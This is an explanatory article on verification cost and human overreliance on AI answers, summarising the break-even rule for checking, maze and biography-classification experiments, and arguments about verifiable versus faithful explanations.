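# Verification cost and whether people check an AI-supplied answer

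## What it costs to check an AI answer, and when checking pays

Verification cost is the time, effort and knowledge a person needs to find out whether a supplied answer is right. Researchers use the term in studies of people who work with AI advice, such as someone who asks a chatbot a factual question, a loan officer who sees a risk score, or a programmer who receives a function from a coding assistant. These systems are often right, but a wrong answer can look exactly like a right one. Psychologists, economists and human–computer interaction researchers have studied how people respond to AI answers, and in particular how often they accept wrong ones.

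A person who gets an answer from an AI system can accept it, check it, or set it aside and solve the problem alone. An accountant who receives a tax figure, for example, can file it, trace it back to the receipts, or work it out from scratch. The last two options overlap, since one way to check a sum is to do it again.

Whichever route the person takes, it ends in accepting or rejecting an answer that was either right or wrong. That gives four outcomes, which Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers, set out in a grid much like this one:

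| | Person accepts the answer | Person rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **AI answer is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **AI answer is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Overreliance is accepting a wrong AI answer. Experimenters usually measure it as the share of wrong answers a person accepts, so someone who accepts six of ten wrong answers has a rate of 60%, however many right answers they also accept. Underreliance is rejecting or overriding a right answer. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, and the same person can fail at both.

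Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, distinguish "outcome-graded" reliance, judged by whether the AI's answer turned out to be right, from "strategy-graded" reliance, judged by whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person. In their example, a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time. The person is unsure and follows the AI in the one case in 100,000 where it is wrong. Graded by outcome, this is overreliance, even though following the AI was plainly the sensible policy. Most experiments grade by outcome, so a high overreliance rate does not by itself prove that participants acted foolishly.

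### What makes an answer easy to check

Verifiability is how well the information shown with an answer lets a person check whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld explain it with the example of an AI system asked whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. If the system answers only "yes", the person has to solve the maze to check the answer, but if it also draws the path, they can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Computer scientists study problems with the same asymmetry, whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check.

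The drawn path is better for confirming an answer than for refuting it. If the path runs through a wall, the person knows it is bad, but another path may exist. Fok and Weld therefore treat verifiability as a spectrum that depends on the person as well as the task and the explanation. A link to a statute makes a legal answer easy for a lawyer to check, but it helps a client much less if they cannot read the statute. Questions such as whether a defendant will reoffend are at the far end of the spectrum, because nothing on the screen can settle them on the day of the decision.

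### The break-even rule

Suppose an AI answer is wrong with probability *p*, and accepting a wrong answer costs the person *L*. Accepting without a look then costs *p·L* on average. A check costs *c*, and it catches and corrects a wrong answer with probability *d*. The errors it misses still cost *p·(1 − d)·L*. Checking is the cheaper course when

*c + p·(1 − d)·L < p·L*, which simplifies to ***p·d·L > c***.

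If an AI answer has a 20% chance of being wrong (*p* = 0.2), a check catches 90% of errors (*d* = 0.9), and an uncaught error loses $10 (*L* = $10), the check is worth 0.2 × 0.9 × $10 = $1.80. For somebody whose time is worth $15 an hour, or 25 cents a minute, checking pays only if it takes less than 7.2 minutes. If the AI improves until *p* = 0.02, the same check is worth 18 cents, or about 43 seconds of that person's time.

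The same comparison can include solving the problem alone. Suppose this takes the person 20 minutes, worth $5 of their time, and they get it wrong one time in ten, which adds $1. Working alone then costs $6 on average, compared with $2 for blind acceptance at *p* = 0.2. A three-minute check is cheapest, at 75 cents for the time plus 20 cents for the errors it misses. But if checking takes as long as solving, it costs $5.20, and blind acceptance becomes the cheapest option.

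The rule leaves out the chance that checking talks someone out of a right answer, which makes a check less valuable. It also leaves out the work of correcting an error. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, include this work in their model of a worker who chooses among the three options. Their "verification surplus" has the same form as *p·d·L − c*, but it replaces *L* with the difference in value between success and failure, multiplied by the chance that the worker's own second attempt succeeds, minus the cost of that attempt. A worker who can spot a mistake but can't fix it therefore gains little from checking.

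*d* also isn't fixed, because longer checking catches more errors. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search with diminishing returns. In the paper's example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to clean up if it is missed. Checking is then worthwhile only if the AI's error rate is above 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Above that threshold, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate. It is roughly 12 minutes for a draft with a 10% chance of an error and under one minute at 1%. In both cases, 0.85% of the drafts still contain an error after checking.

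[Correction to the sentence above, which slipped into the first person. It should read: "In both cases 0.85% of the finished drafts still contain an error."]

A more accurate AI saves this worker time but doesn't lower the error rate in the finished work, until it is accurate enough that the worker stops checking. Making checking easier does lower the error rate, because it lowers the threshold. The error rate's exact constancy as the AI improves depends on the search formula, and Lijo finds that the rate drifts under other assumptions about how fast people find errors.

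### When the AI is rarely wrong

The dollar example shows the same thing. Suppose a person receives 1,000 answers, and each check takes one minute, which costs 25 cents. At *p* = 0.2, each check is worth $1.80, so the person checks every answer, catches 180 of the 200 errors and misses 20. At *p* = 0.02, each check is worth 18 cents, so the person checks nothing and misses all 20 errors. Skipping each check was reasonable, because checking all the answers would have cost $250 to avoid $180 of losses. The person misses 20 errors in both cases, even though the AI's error rate is ten times lower in the second.

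A person who stops checking also stops learning whether *p* is still 0.02. In Lijo's example, 95% confidence that the error rate is below the threshold requires 352 consecutive audited drafts without an error.

The value of a check also depends on who bears the loss. If a wrong answer costs the employer $100 and the worker $10, then at *p* = 0.02 the check is worth $1.80 to the employer but only 18 cents to the worker who would do it. Huang and colleagues show that workers in this position can rationally check less than is good for the employer, even in a model without bias or laziness, and that a small difference in checking skill can abruptly change which option a worker chooses. Gérard Cachon, a Wharton professor, says in the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* that the better the AI, the more a firm must pay to keep people inspecting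 its output.

Evidence from people is less clear-cut than the models. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) had 193 participants choose uncrewed vehicles for missions with a decision aid that was correct on either 65% or 90% of trials. Participants who saw a full breakdown of the aid's calculations rejected 76% of its wrong recommendations when it was less reliable and 65% when it was more reliable. Among those who saw a sparser display, that share barely changed, and reliability had no statistically significant effect across the two displays combined.

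### A choice or a habit

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) give one of two competing accounts of why people accept wrong answers. They argue that people choose strategically, perhaps without noticing, by weighing the effort of engaging with a problem against what they stand to gain. If so, an explanation that takes as long to read as the problem takes to solve should not affect overreliance. Overreliance should fall when the explanation is easier to check, when the problem is so hard that a checkable explanation saves a lot of work, or when a right answer earns more. The researchers tested these predictions in maze experiments that varied the effort of checking.

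Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, start from dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, automatic kind that relies on rules of thumb (System 1) and a slow, deliberate kind that takes effort (System 2). People spend most of the day in the fast mode. When they see a stream of AI answers, they form a general impression of how good the AI is and apply it to every case, so an explanation makes the AI seem competent whatever its content. This account predicts that better explanations will help less than expected as long as nobody reads them closely, and that cognitive forcing interventions will help. These are steps built into a decision to interrupt quick acceptance, such as a delay or a requirement that people give their own answer first. Doctors already use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose.

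The habit account also leads researchers to expect differences between people. Need for Cognition is a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys and seeks out effortful thinking, and Buçinca and colleagues treat it as a stable trait. People who score high on it should get more out of an explanation once something prompts them to look at it. A meal-planning experiment with three forcing interventions compared high and low scorers.

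The accounts overlap more than their labels suggest. Dual-process theory also holds that slow thinking takes effort, and Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that one can read a forcing intervention as a change in costs. Their predictions differ most clearly when checking takes almost no effort and a mistake would be serious. Almost everyone should check in that case if people weigh costs, but if they act from habit, many will still accept the wrong answer until something stops them.

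A mistaken belief about the AI can produce the same behaviour as either. People decide whether to check using the *p* they believe, so someone who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are will skip worthwhile checks. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers, so the results are not evidence about people. When he gave the reviewer an error rate one-tenth of the true one, it checked seven fewer of nine figures than it did with the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

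### How researchers measure checking

Agreement with wrong answers is the most common measure, but it can mislead on its own. Suppose the AI gives the wrong answer B and 50 of 100 people choose B. If 40 of 100 similar people choose B without seeing an AI answer, most of that agreement would have happened anyway. Researchers can separate the AI's influence from the difficulty of the question by using an unaided baseline, meaning how well people do on the same questions without an AI answer. Gegoff and colleagues list the lack of one among their study's limitations. Researchers can also collect people's answers before showing them the AI's, then count how often those who were right at first keep their answer after wrong advice.

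In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked 1,501 people in July 2024 to judge 30 statements each as true or false. For each statement, people saw OpenAI's GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true and a Google search link. They spent 46.8 seconds per statement on average. They clicked the link in 36.0% of cases but said they had used an outside source in 63.7%. Some may have searched in a separate tab and some may have overstated how much they checked, so either figure alone could mislead. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when it gave even odds, which is the direction the break-even rule predicts.

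Even when people check an AI answer, they may not catch its errors. Participants in that experiment classified 73.5% of statements correctly, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI. They did better than the AI when its confidence was low and worse when its confidence was high, which Agarwal and colleagues attribute mainly to participants putting too much faith in their own information.

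How much a passed check should reassure a user depends on *d*, the share of errors the check catches. If *p* = 0.2 and a check catches 90% of errors and never raises a false alarm, an answer that passes has a 2.4% chance of being wrong. If the check catches only 30%, the chance is still about 15%. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing AI agents, found that participants checked less when the generated code was too large or unfamiliar to inspect efficiently, and warns that users may not recognise when a passed check is weak evidence. Checking only answers that look odd also misses plausible errors. In a US survey by Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), reported in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, 11% of those who answered a question about checking said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know.

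## Maze experiments that varied the cost of checking

In most experiments, people who saw an AI system's answer with an explanation accepted about as many wrong answers as people who saw only the answer, and sometimes more, although many researchers had expected explanations to help people catch mistakes. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that the choice of tasks explained this result. In one earlier experiment, participants answered questions about a passage of text, and the AI supplied an answer with a written explanation. Reading the explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage, so it saved participants little work.

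To test this idea, the researchers needed a task in which they could separately change how hard it was to solve a problem and how hard it was to check an answer. They chose mazes and ran five studies with 731 paid participants in the United States.

### The task

Each participant saw a maze with a starting point and four possible exits, and had to say which exit could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested one, and the participant could accept it or choose another. When the AI is wrong, someone guessing blindly among four exits picks its suggestion only 25% of the time. In a yes-or-no task, they would agree with half of the wrong answers and seem to be overrelying.

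The mazes were 10×10 squares (easy), 25×25 (medium) or 50×50 (hard). Six people tried them beforehand without help. The researchers kept an easy maze only if all six found the exit, and kept a medium or hard maze only if at least one of them failed.

The researchers, not an AI system, wrote the suggestions in advance. They made 80% of them right, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot studies across all three maze sizes. They also drew a path for each suggestion and showed these paths to some participants. Wrong suggestions had paths that went through a wall, while right ones had correct paths, so a participant who carefully followed the whole path could always find out whether the answer was right.

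Participants first solved a few mazes alone and then practised with the AI, learning after each maze whether they had been right. The AI made mistakes during practice, so everyone had a chance to see it fail. The test gave no feedback. People with easy and medium mazes answered 30 test questions, six of them with a wrong suggestion, and people with hard mazes answered half as many. The researchers did not reveal the AI's accuracy, to keep differences in trust out of the comparison. In their pilot studies, even a progress bar or a name for the AI had affected the results.

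### Larger mazes and highlighted paths

In the first study, half of the 340 participants saw only the suggested exit, and the other half also saw the path highlighted on the maze. Without the path, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones. The highlights made no detectable difference in easy mazes, but they reduced overreliance in hard ones and made people's answers more accurate. The researchers had also predicted a reduction in medium mazes, but it did not clearly appear.

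The estimates in the paper's tables are model coefficients, not percentage points. For hard mazes, the difference between seeing no path and seeing a highlighted one is 1.74 in log-odds. The odds are the chance of accepting a wrong answer divided by the chance of rejecting it, so this estimate means they were *e*^1.74, or about 5.7, times as high without the path. The model puts 95% probability on a coefficient between 0.89 and 2.76, or odds between 2.4 and 16 times as high.

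An earlier workshop paper by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), *When Do XAI Methods Work?*, gives enough coefficients from a similar analysis of the same study to work out approximate rates. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.) For a typical participant and a typical maze, they correspond to the following levels of overreliance:

| Maze | Suggestion only | Suggestion with highlighted path |
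|---|---|---|
| Easy (10×10) | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Medium (25×25) | 20% | 9% |
| Hard (50×50) | 67% | 27% |

The figures in the table were converted from model estimates and are not observed averages. Because people and mazes vary, the averages across all participants would be closer to 50%.

The table shows an inconclusive result for medium mazes. The estimated rate of overreliance falls by about half with highlights, but the 95% interval for the difference in log odds runs from −0.31 to 2.08, so the data fit both a slight increase in overreliance and an eightfold reduction in its odds. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that these mazes were not hard enough for the highlights to save much effort. Another possibility is that the highlights helped but the study was too small to show it.

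The result for easy mazes is also weak evidence, but for a different reason. Hardly anybody accepted a wrong suggestion in an easy maze, so there was almost no overreliance for the highlights to reduce. The researchers count the result as confirming their prediction that highlights would make no difference in easy mazes.

Overreliance seems to depend on how much easier it is to check the answer than to solve the maze. Following one highlighted line is much quicker than solving a 50×50 maze, but both take only a moment in a 10×10 maze. The absolute effort of checking probably matters too. Even with highlights, typical overreliance rises from under 1% in easy mazes to 27% in hard ones, where the line is longer and a wall is easier to miss.

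Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, criticise studies that measure overreliance without first asking for each person's own answer. The maze studies did not ask for one. This mainly affects the comparison between maze sizes, because people make more mistakes in larger mazes and some of those mistakes will match the AI's by chance. It matters less for the effect of highlights in hard mazes, where both groups faced mazes of the same size. Blind guessing would produce only 25%, so chance cannot explain most of the 67% figure.

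The researchers also expected the effect of highlights in hard mazes to depend on Need for Cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. They found no sign of this. In an unplanned analysis, they found that highlights in medium mazes had less effect on people with high scores.

### The same path in words

The second study tested whether the form of the path mattered. The researchers recruited 170 new participants and gave them the path as a list of moves beside the maze, such as "left, left, up, right." To check it, participants had to trace the moves through the maze. The researchers compared them with the 170 people from the first study who had seen highlights.

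The odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about five times as high with the written path as with the highlighted one in both medium and hard mazes (coefficient 1.63 in each). The written path was no better than no path in mazes of any size.

This result is some of the clearest evidence in the paper that effort matters, because the list and the line describe the same route and contain the same illegal move, but the line is much easier to follow. It also counts against the theory that explanations increase overreliance simply by making an AI look competent. If that were the main effect, people should have accepted more wrong suggestions with the written paths than with no explanation, but an unplanned analysis found no such increase.

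The comparison has a weakness because its highlight group was the same 170 people as in the first study. If they happened to be unusually careful, both studies would overstate the benefit of highlights.

### Making the error obvious

In the third study, the researchers tested whether a clear enough display could eliminate overreliance. In the ordinary highlight display, the line continued through the wall to the suggested exit. The researchers added two versions for hard mazes. In one, shown to 16 new participants, the line stopped at the wall. In the other, shown to 15 others, the line turned blue after crossing the wall. The researchers compared these groups with the participants who had done hard mazes in the first two studies, 85 for each of the earlier displays.

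Nobody who saw the blue line accepted a wrong suggestion. When the line stopped at the wall, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions than with a written path or no path, but not clearly fewer than with ordinary highlights.

Zero out of 15 people leaves a lot of uncertainty. If 18% of people would accept at least one wrong suggestion with this display, a group of 15 would have about a 5% chance of including none of them. The model estimates the difference between ordinary highlights and the blue line at 39.8, with an interval from 3.8 to 152. The estimate is this large and imprecise because a logistic model has no finite estimate for a rate of exactly zero. The blue line worked better, but the data don't establish by how much. The researchers describe the study as exploratory and did not register any predictions.

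In the break-even rule, the blue line both lowers the cost of a check (*c*) and raises the share of errors a check catches (*d*). With ordinary highlights, a participant has to follow the line and notice where it crosses a wall, and could miss the crossing even after a real effort. Participants may also have learned during practice that blue meant "wrong", in which case they could reject the suggestion without looking at the walls.

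The 0% result is hard to apply elsewhere. To colour the line, a system has to detect that its own path is illegal, and a system that can do that could withhold the answer or look for another one. The blue line shows that people reject an answer when the screen marks the error for them, but users of AI systems usually have to find the error themselves.

The same ambiguity affects the comparison between highlighted and written paths, to a lesser degree. Someone who accepts a wrong suggestion may have decided checking was not worth the effort, or may have checked and missed the error. The time each participant spent on each maze could help separate the two, but the studies' main measure was whether people accepted wrong suggestions.

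### A penny or fifty cents

If people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, a larger reward for a right answer should also reduce overreliance. In the fourth study, 114 new participants did hard mazes, half of them with highlights and half without. Each participant earned a bonus of $0.01 per correct maze in one half of the test and $0.50 in the other.

People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was larger. The odds of accepting one were about 2.5 times as high with a one-cent bonus as with a 50-cent bonus (coefficient 0.93, interval 0.41 to 1.46). Highlights had a larger effect, with the odds about 12 times as high without them. None of these people had taken part in the earlier studies, so this is an independent replication of the main result for hard mazes.

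Under the break-even rule, a check is worth *p·d·L*, where *p* is the chance that the AI is wrong, *d* is the share of errors the check catches, and *L* is the loss from an uncaught error. The paper gives the AI's error rate as 20%. If a check catches every error, it is worth 0.2 × $0.50 = 10 cents with the larger bonus and 0.2 cents with the smaller one. Participants in the other studies received $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. At that rate, checking is worthwhile if it takes less than 30 seconds with the larger bonus, or less than 0.6 seconds with the smaller one.

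The true error share in this study may have been closer to 25%. The researchers added one maze with a wrong suggestion to divide the errors evenly between the two bonuses, which would make four errors in 16 mazes instead of three in 15. At 25%, the limits would be about 38 seconds and 0.75 seconds.

Thirty seconds may have been just enough time to solve a hard maze. In the first study, participants with hard mazes had about 20 minutes for some 22 mazes, including practice, as well as the instructions and questionnaires, which leaves less than 55 seconds per maze. So the larger bonus might just have justified solving a hard maze and would easily have justified following a highlighted line, while the one-cent bonus would not have justified either.

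Thirty seconds is also an upper limit, because it assumes that the person always finds the right exit. In the pilot studies, people working alone were only 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the AI. At those rates, using their own answers instead of the AI's would have earned them an extra 1.75 cents per maze, which is worth about five seconds of their time. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models this situation formally. In its model, effort can make it rational to accept an AI's answer even for someone who would be more accurate alone. The paper proposes a bonus for independent decisions as a remedy.

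Money alone cannot explain what participants did. The first study paid no bonus, so a person who cared only about money would have accepted every suggestion. Yet the converted estimates imply that a typical participant rejected about a third of the wrong suggestions in hard mazes without highlights, and almost three quarters in hard mazes with them. Some people probably wanted to be right, and a few said they enjoyed the mazes. This may also explain why a bonus 50 times as large had a fairly modest effect. If a right answer was already worth 50 cents to someone, raising the bonus from 1 cent to 50 cents only about doubled the answer's total value, from 51 cents to $1.00.

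The design may have made the bonus seem more important than it would in ordinary work, because every participant experienced both bonuses and could compare them. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose this design because people judge gains against a reference point. A group that had seen only the 50-cent bonus might have responded less strongly.

### Putting a price on an explanation

The last study measured how much participants would pay for an explanation. It used cognitive effort discounting, which measures how much money people will give up to avoid mental effort. The method resembles older experiments on waiting. In an example from *Domain-general cognitive motivation*, someone who finds $10 today and $25 in a month equally attractive treats the delay as a cost of $15.

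Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013) introduced the method with a memory task in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* Participants saw a series of letters and had to say whether each one matched the letter a certain number of places earlier. Looking back four places is harder than looking back one. Participants repeatedly chose between $2.00 for a harder version and a smaller amount for the easiest one. After each choice, the researchers raised or lowered the smaller amount until the two options were about equally attractive. On average, young adults would give up $1.02 of the $2.00 to look back one place instead of four.

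Vasconcelos and colleagues adapted this method to their mazes with 76 new participants. Each participant chose between doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and doing it with the suggestion and an explanation, at first for 50 credits. The offer for the explained version rose to 75 credits if they went without the explanation and fell to 25 if they chose the explanation. After five choices, the researchers subtracted the final offer from 100 to get the value of the explanation. For example, someone who ended at 70 credits was willing to give up 30 credits for the explanation.

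In medium mazes, participants valued highlights about 19 credits more than written paths. They valued highlights about 17 credits more in medium mazes than in easy ones. The workshop paper by Vasconcelos and colleagues gives approximate values of 25 credits for highlights and 7 for written paths in the first comparison, and 27 credits in medium mazes and 10 in easy ones in the second. In medium mazes, 100 credits were worth 10 cents, so participants would give up about 2.5 cents for highlights. At 20 cents a minute, that equals roughly eight seconds.

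These prices can reflect accuracy as well as effort. Westbrook and colleagues told participants that payment depended on keeping up their effort, not on how well they did. The maze study paid credits only for correct answers, so an explanation could be worth buying because it made a correct answer more likely. For example, someone who would be right 80% of the time without an explanation and 95% of the time with one would accept about 84 credits with the explanation instead of 100 without it, even if both options took the same effort, because both would earn about 80 credits on average. Accuracy alone would account for that 16-credit difference.

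The paper's formula for adjusting the offers also has a problem. When a participant chooses the explanation, the next offer is the average of the current offer and the one before it. A participant who chose the explanation twice in a row would see the offer fall from 50 to 25 and then rise to 37.5, when it should keep falling. Someone who chose it all five times would get a value of about 67 credits instead of one close to 100. If the experiment used the formula as printed, its results would understate the value of explanations to the people who wanted them most. The order of the results is more informative than the exact prices.

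Vasconcelos and colleagues see these prices as evidence that people choose strategically whether to rely on an AI. In support of this, participants paid more for highlights than for written paths, and highlights had reduced overreliance in mazes of the same size. Participants also valued highlights more in medium mazes than in easy ones, but this is weaker evidence because the first study had not found a clear reduction in overreliance in either. People who can price an explanation when asked may not make the same calculation each time they see an AI's answer.

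### From mazes to other tasks

Before using mazes, the researchers tried a task closer to everyday uses of AI. Participants answered questions about Wikipedia text, which was one paragraph long in the easy version and five in the hard version. In some conditions, the AI's answer was highlighted in the text. The researchers preregistered two such studies. The expected effects did not appear, and the researchers stopped both early without publishing the figures.

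The researchers suggest that five paragraphs were not hard enough. Some participants who had the long text and no highlights said they had skimmed or searched it (at least 7 of 17 in one study and 17 of 57 in the other). This is plausible, because someone looking for a date or a name doesn't need to read every sentence. But the researchers give much the same reason for the medium-maze results, and a similar one for some other teams' results. Whenever an AI's explanation fails to reduce overreliance, researchers can say afterwards that it did not save enough effort. A stricter test would measure how long people take to solve a problem and to check an answer, then use the difference to predict when an explanation will help.

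The explanations in the maze studies were also unusually good, in that every wrong suggestion came with a path that visibly broke the rules. Outside the laboratory, an AI system can give a wrong answer with an explanation that contains no obvious error, or one that does not reflect how the system reached its answer. In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Helena Vasconcelos says that developers have few techniques for producing explanations that are much easier to check than the task is to do, and suggests that they may need to build some.

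Mazes also leave out one part of verification cost, the knowledge needed to check an answer. Anyone can see that a line crosses a wall, and a participant who wants to be more certain can look for another 30 seconds. Someone who knows nothing about contract law can't check a legal answer by looking at it longer. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, point out another difference. A harder maze takes more effort, but it still has one clear solution that people can find if they keep trying. A medical image can be hard to read because several diagnoses are plausible, and more effort may not settle which one is right.

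## Explanations that do not help people check hard decisions

Zhang and colleagues studied decisions that are hard because several answers look plausible. They asked 200 people to read short online biographies and decide whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. A biography takes about the same effort to read whether the profession is obvious or hard to tell.

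Participants saw an AI system's guess above each biography. The guess came from a simple statistical model based only on which words appeared, and it was right on 89% of test cases. For 97 participants, the screen also highlighted the words that counted most for and against the guess. The other 103 saw only the guess. Researchers call such highlights feature-based explanations because they show which features of the input influenced the model.

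### Measuring difficulty by disagreement

The study focused on 14 biographies that the AI misclassified. Each participant classified nine of them without AI, then the other five with AI, mixed in with 14 that it classified correctly. The split was random, so every biography had an unaided baseline. Participants did not learn how accurate the AI was or whether their own answers were right.

The difficulty score came from the unaided answers. If *a* is the share of people who chose the most popular answer, the score is

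*d = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8*.

The difficulty score is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the answers are spread evenly over the five professions. The easiest biography scored 0.055, with about 96% of people giving the same answer. It described a woman with a degree in elementary education who began her career at an elementary school, and the AI called her a professor. The hardest scored 0.611, with 51% agreement. It described the founder of a centre that uses movement to help children with learning difficulties. The dataset lists her as a teacher, and the AI chose psychologist.

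### Less overreliance on easy biographies only

Participants accepted more wrong guesses as difficulty rose, and the increase was steeper with highlights than without. The paper's coefficients imply that for the easiest biography, the odds of accepting a wrong guess were about 2.7 times as high without highlights as with them. The odds were equal at a difficulty score of about 0.5, and for the hardest biography they were about 1.3 times as high with highlights as without.

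The researchers also sorted the biographies into three groups. Converted from their model estimates, these are the approximate shares of typical participants who chose the AI's wrong answer:

| Biographies | No AI | AI's guess only | Guess with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (score below 0.25) | 4% | 21% | 13% |
| Medium (0.25 to 0.5) | 26% | 48% | 43% |
| Hard (above 0.5) | 51% | 74% | 77% |

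The AI's guess misled people even about easy biographies, which surprised the researchers. Highlights removed about half of that effect.

The evidence for the overall pattern is modest. The test of whether the effect of highlights changed with difficulty gave *p* = 0.039, but a similar test on accuracy gave *p* = 0.118, and highlights made no significant difference within any of the three groups. The easy and hard groups had only three biographies each. The statistical model accounted for differences between participants but not between biographies, so another set of 14 might give a different result.

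The evidence that highlights do harm on hard decisions is weaker still. The estimated increase in how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers is three percentage points, and people with highlights were right slightly more often on the same biographies (20% against 18%). Both rates could rise because there were five options, so people who rejected the AI's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

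The "No AI" column shows that about half of the participants chose the same wrong answer as the AI to a hard biography without seeing the AI's suggestion, so much of the 74% cannot be attributed to the AI. Some of those answers were also defensible. One hard biography describes a woman who "served as a professor of public policy at Harvard for 10 years". The dataset lists her as a psychologist, so anyone who agreed with the AI that she was a professor counted as overreliant, even though checking the text would not have revealed the mistake.

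### Why a path helps where highlighted words do not

In the maze experiments, highlighted paths reduced overreliance in the hardest mazes and made no detectable difference in the easiest. The results for the biographies were the reverse. The two results are compatible because people need to know different things to use each explanation.

Anyone who knows that a path may not cross a wall can check a highlighted path without solving the maze, but there is no such rule for checking highlighted words. Suppose the AI calls the elementary school teacher a professor and highlights "University" and "master's degree". A reader who already thinks she is a teacher can see that the AI gave too much weight to her qualifications. But a reader who is torn between teacher and psychologist for the founder of the movement centre learns only which words led the AI to choose psychologist, not whether they should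 have. Zhang and colleagues likewise suggest that people who are unsure of the answer have nothing to check the AI against.

In an earlier experiment that they cite, Xinru Wang and Ming Yin similarly found that feature-based explanations improved reliance in a task participants knew something about, but not in a less familiar one.

The easy cases also differed, with almost no overreliance to reduce in easy mazes, whereas about a fifth of people without highlights accepted wrong guesses about easy biographies. This account of the two results is an inference, since neither experiment compared both sorts of explanation on the same task. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of reliance measures, points out that researchers often leave out task difficulty when they measure reliance, so few other studies can help. A study that averages over easy and hard cases could report no effect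 even if highlights help with some of them.

### The case for verifiability

Complementary performance means that a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. Fok and Weld argue more broadly that explanations help achieve this only to the extent that they let the person verify the AI's answer.

Suppose a person working alone is right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *a*. If the person cannot tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, they can follow it every time and score *a*, or ignore it and score *h*. If they can always tell, they accept the right answers and solve the other problems themselves, which gives

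*a + (1 − a)·h*.

In Fok and Weld's example, a person who is right 80% of the time works with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Together they score 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%, so even a poor AI helps a little if its answers are easy to verify. The formula assumes the person does as well as usual on the problems the AI gets wrong, which can fail when the same problems are hard for both.

Two of their examples use highlighted text to explain an AI's answer, but the highlighting makes only one of the answers easy to check. In the first, an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the words in a trusted article that say so. Reading those words is enough to check the answer. In the second, an AI wrongly classifies a film review as positive. The review opens with praise for the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. Highlighted praise would be evidence for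 the AI's answer, but the reader would still have to read the whole review to find out that the answer is wrong.

Highlights can also expose a bad reason. If a highlight shows that an AI diagnosed lung cancer from a mark outside the lung, a doctor should doubt the diagnosis. But the diagnosis may still be right, so the doctor has to examine the scan anyway and saves no time.

Fok and Weld support their claim with a list of 29 results from earlier studies. They judge that the explanations let people verify the AI's answer in five cases, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24 cases, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but so did teams in which the person saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The split is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already known.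 A stricter test would have other people rate the explanations without seeing the results.

In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a later study consistent with the earlier findings, people judged whether tutors had praised students appropriately. Highlighting parts of the text had no significant effect by itself, and people working with the AI did not outperform both the AI alone and people alone.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a rival account, in which an explanation is valuable if it gives people information they lack. Its reanalysis of earlier experiments found that explanations added little to what people already knew when they judged whether a text was positive or negative. But all three types of explanation reliably improved people's decisions when they tried to detect deception, a task in which Fok and Weld class explanations as unverifiable. These results are compatible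 with Fok and Weld's account, because people can improve without outperforming the AI, but they show that an explanation can be useful even if it doesn't let people verify the answer.

### Does the explanation have to be true to the AI's reasoning?

The most serious objection to this view is that an explanation may be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect how the AI reached its answer. An unfaithful explanation seems deceptive, and a person who relies on it may misjudge what the AI can do.

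Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations help people learn an AI's strengths and weaknesses over time, but argue that verifiability matters more for a single decision. People often reach an answer by intuition and work out the argument for it afterwards. The argument does not describe how they found the answer, but others can still check it. By contrast, a complete list of the numerical weights in a large model would be faithful but almost useless for checking one answer.

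The reply works when a check can settle the question, as with a maze, where a valid path is valid however the AI found it. It is weaker when the person cannot check the answer and has to decide how far to trust the AI. The doctor looking at the lung scan, for example, learns something from the highlighted mark only if the AI used it to reach its answer.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give the reply a mathematical form, which they call "verifiability without transparency". In one example, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser checks randomly chosen requirements against fixed records. If one of 50 requirements is violated, checking one at random has a 2% chance of finding it, and checking ten different requirements has a 20% chance. These chances do not depend on how the AI made the schedule or how it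 defends it.

Each extra check in this method makes it harder for a false claim to pass, but also gives a tired or careless person another chance to reject a true one. The paper proves limits on both kinds of error, given assumptions about how reliably people check. Its simulations used only AI models, so they do not show whether people meet those assumptions.

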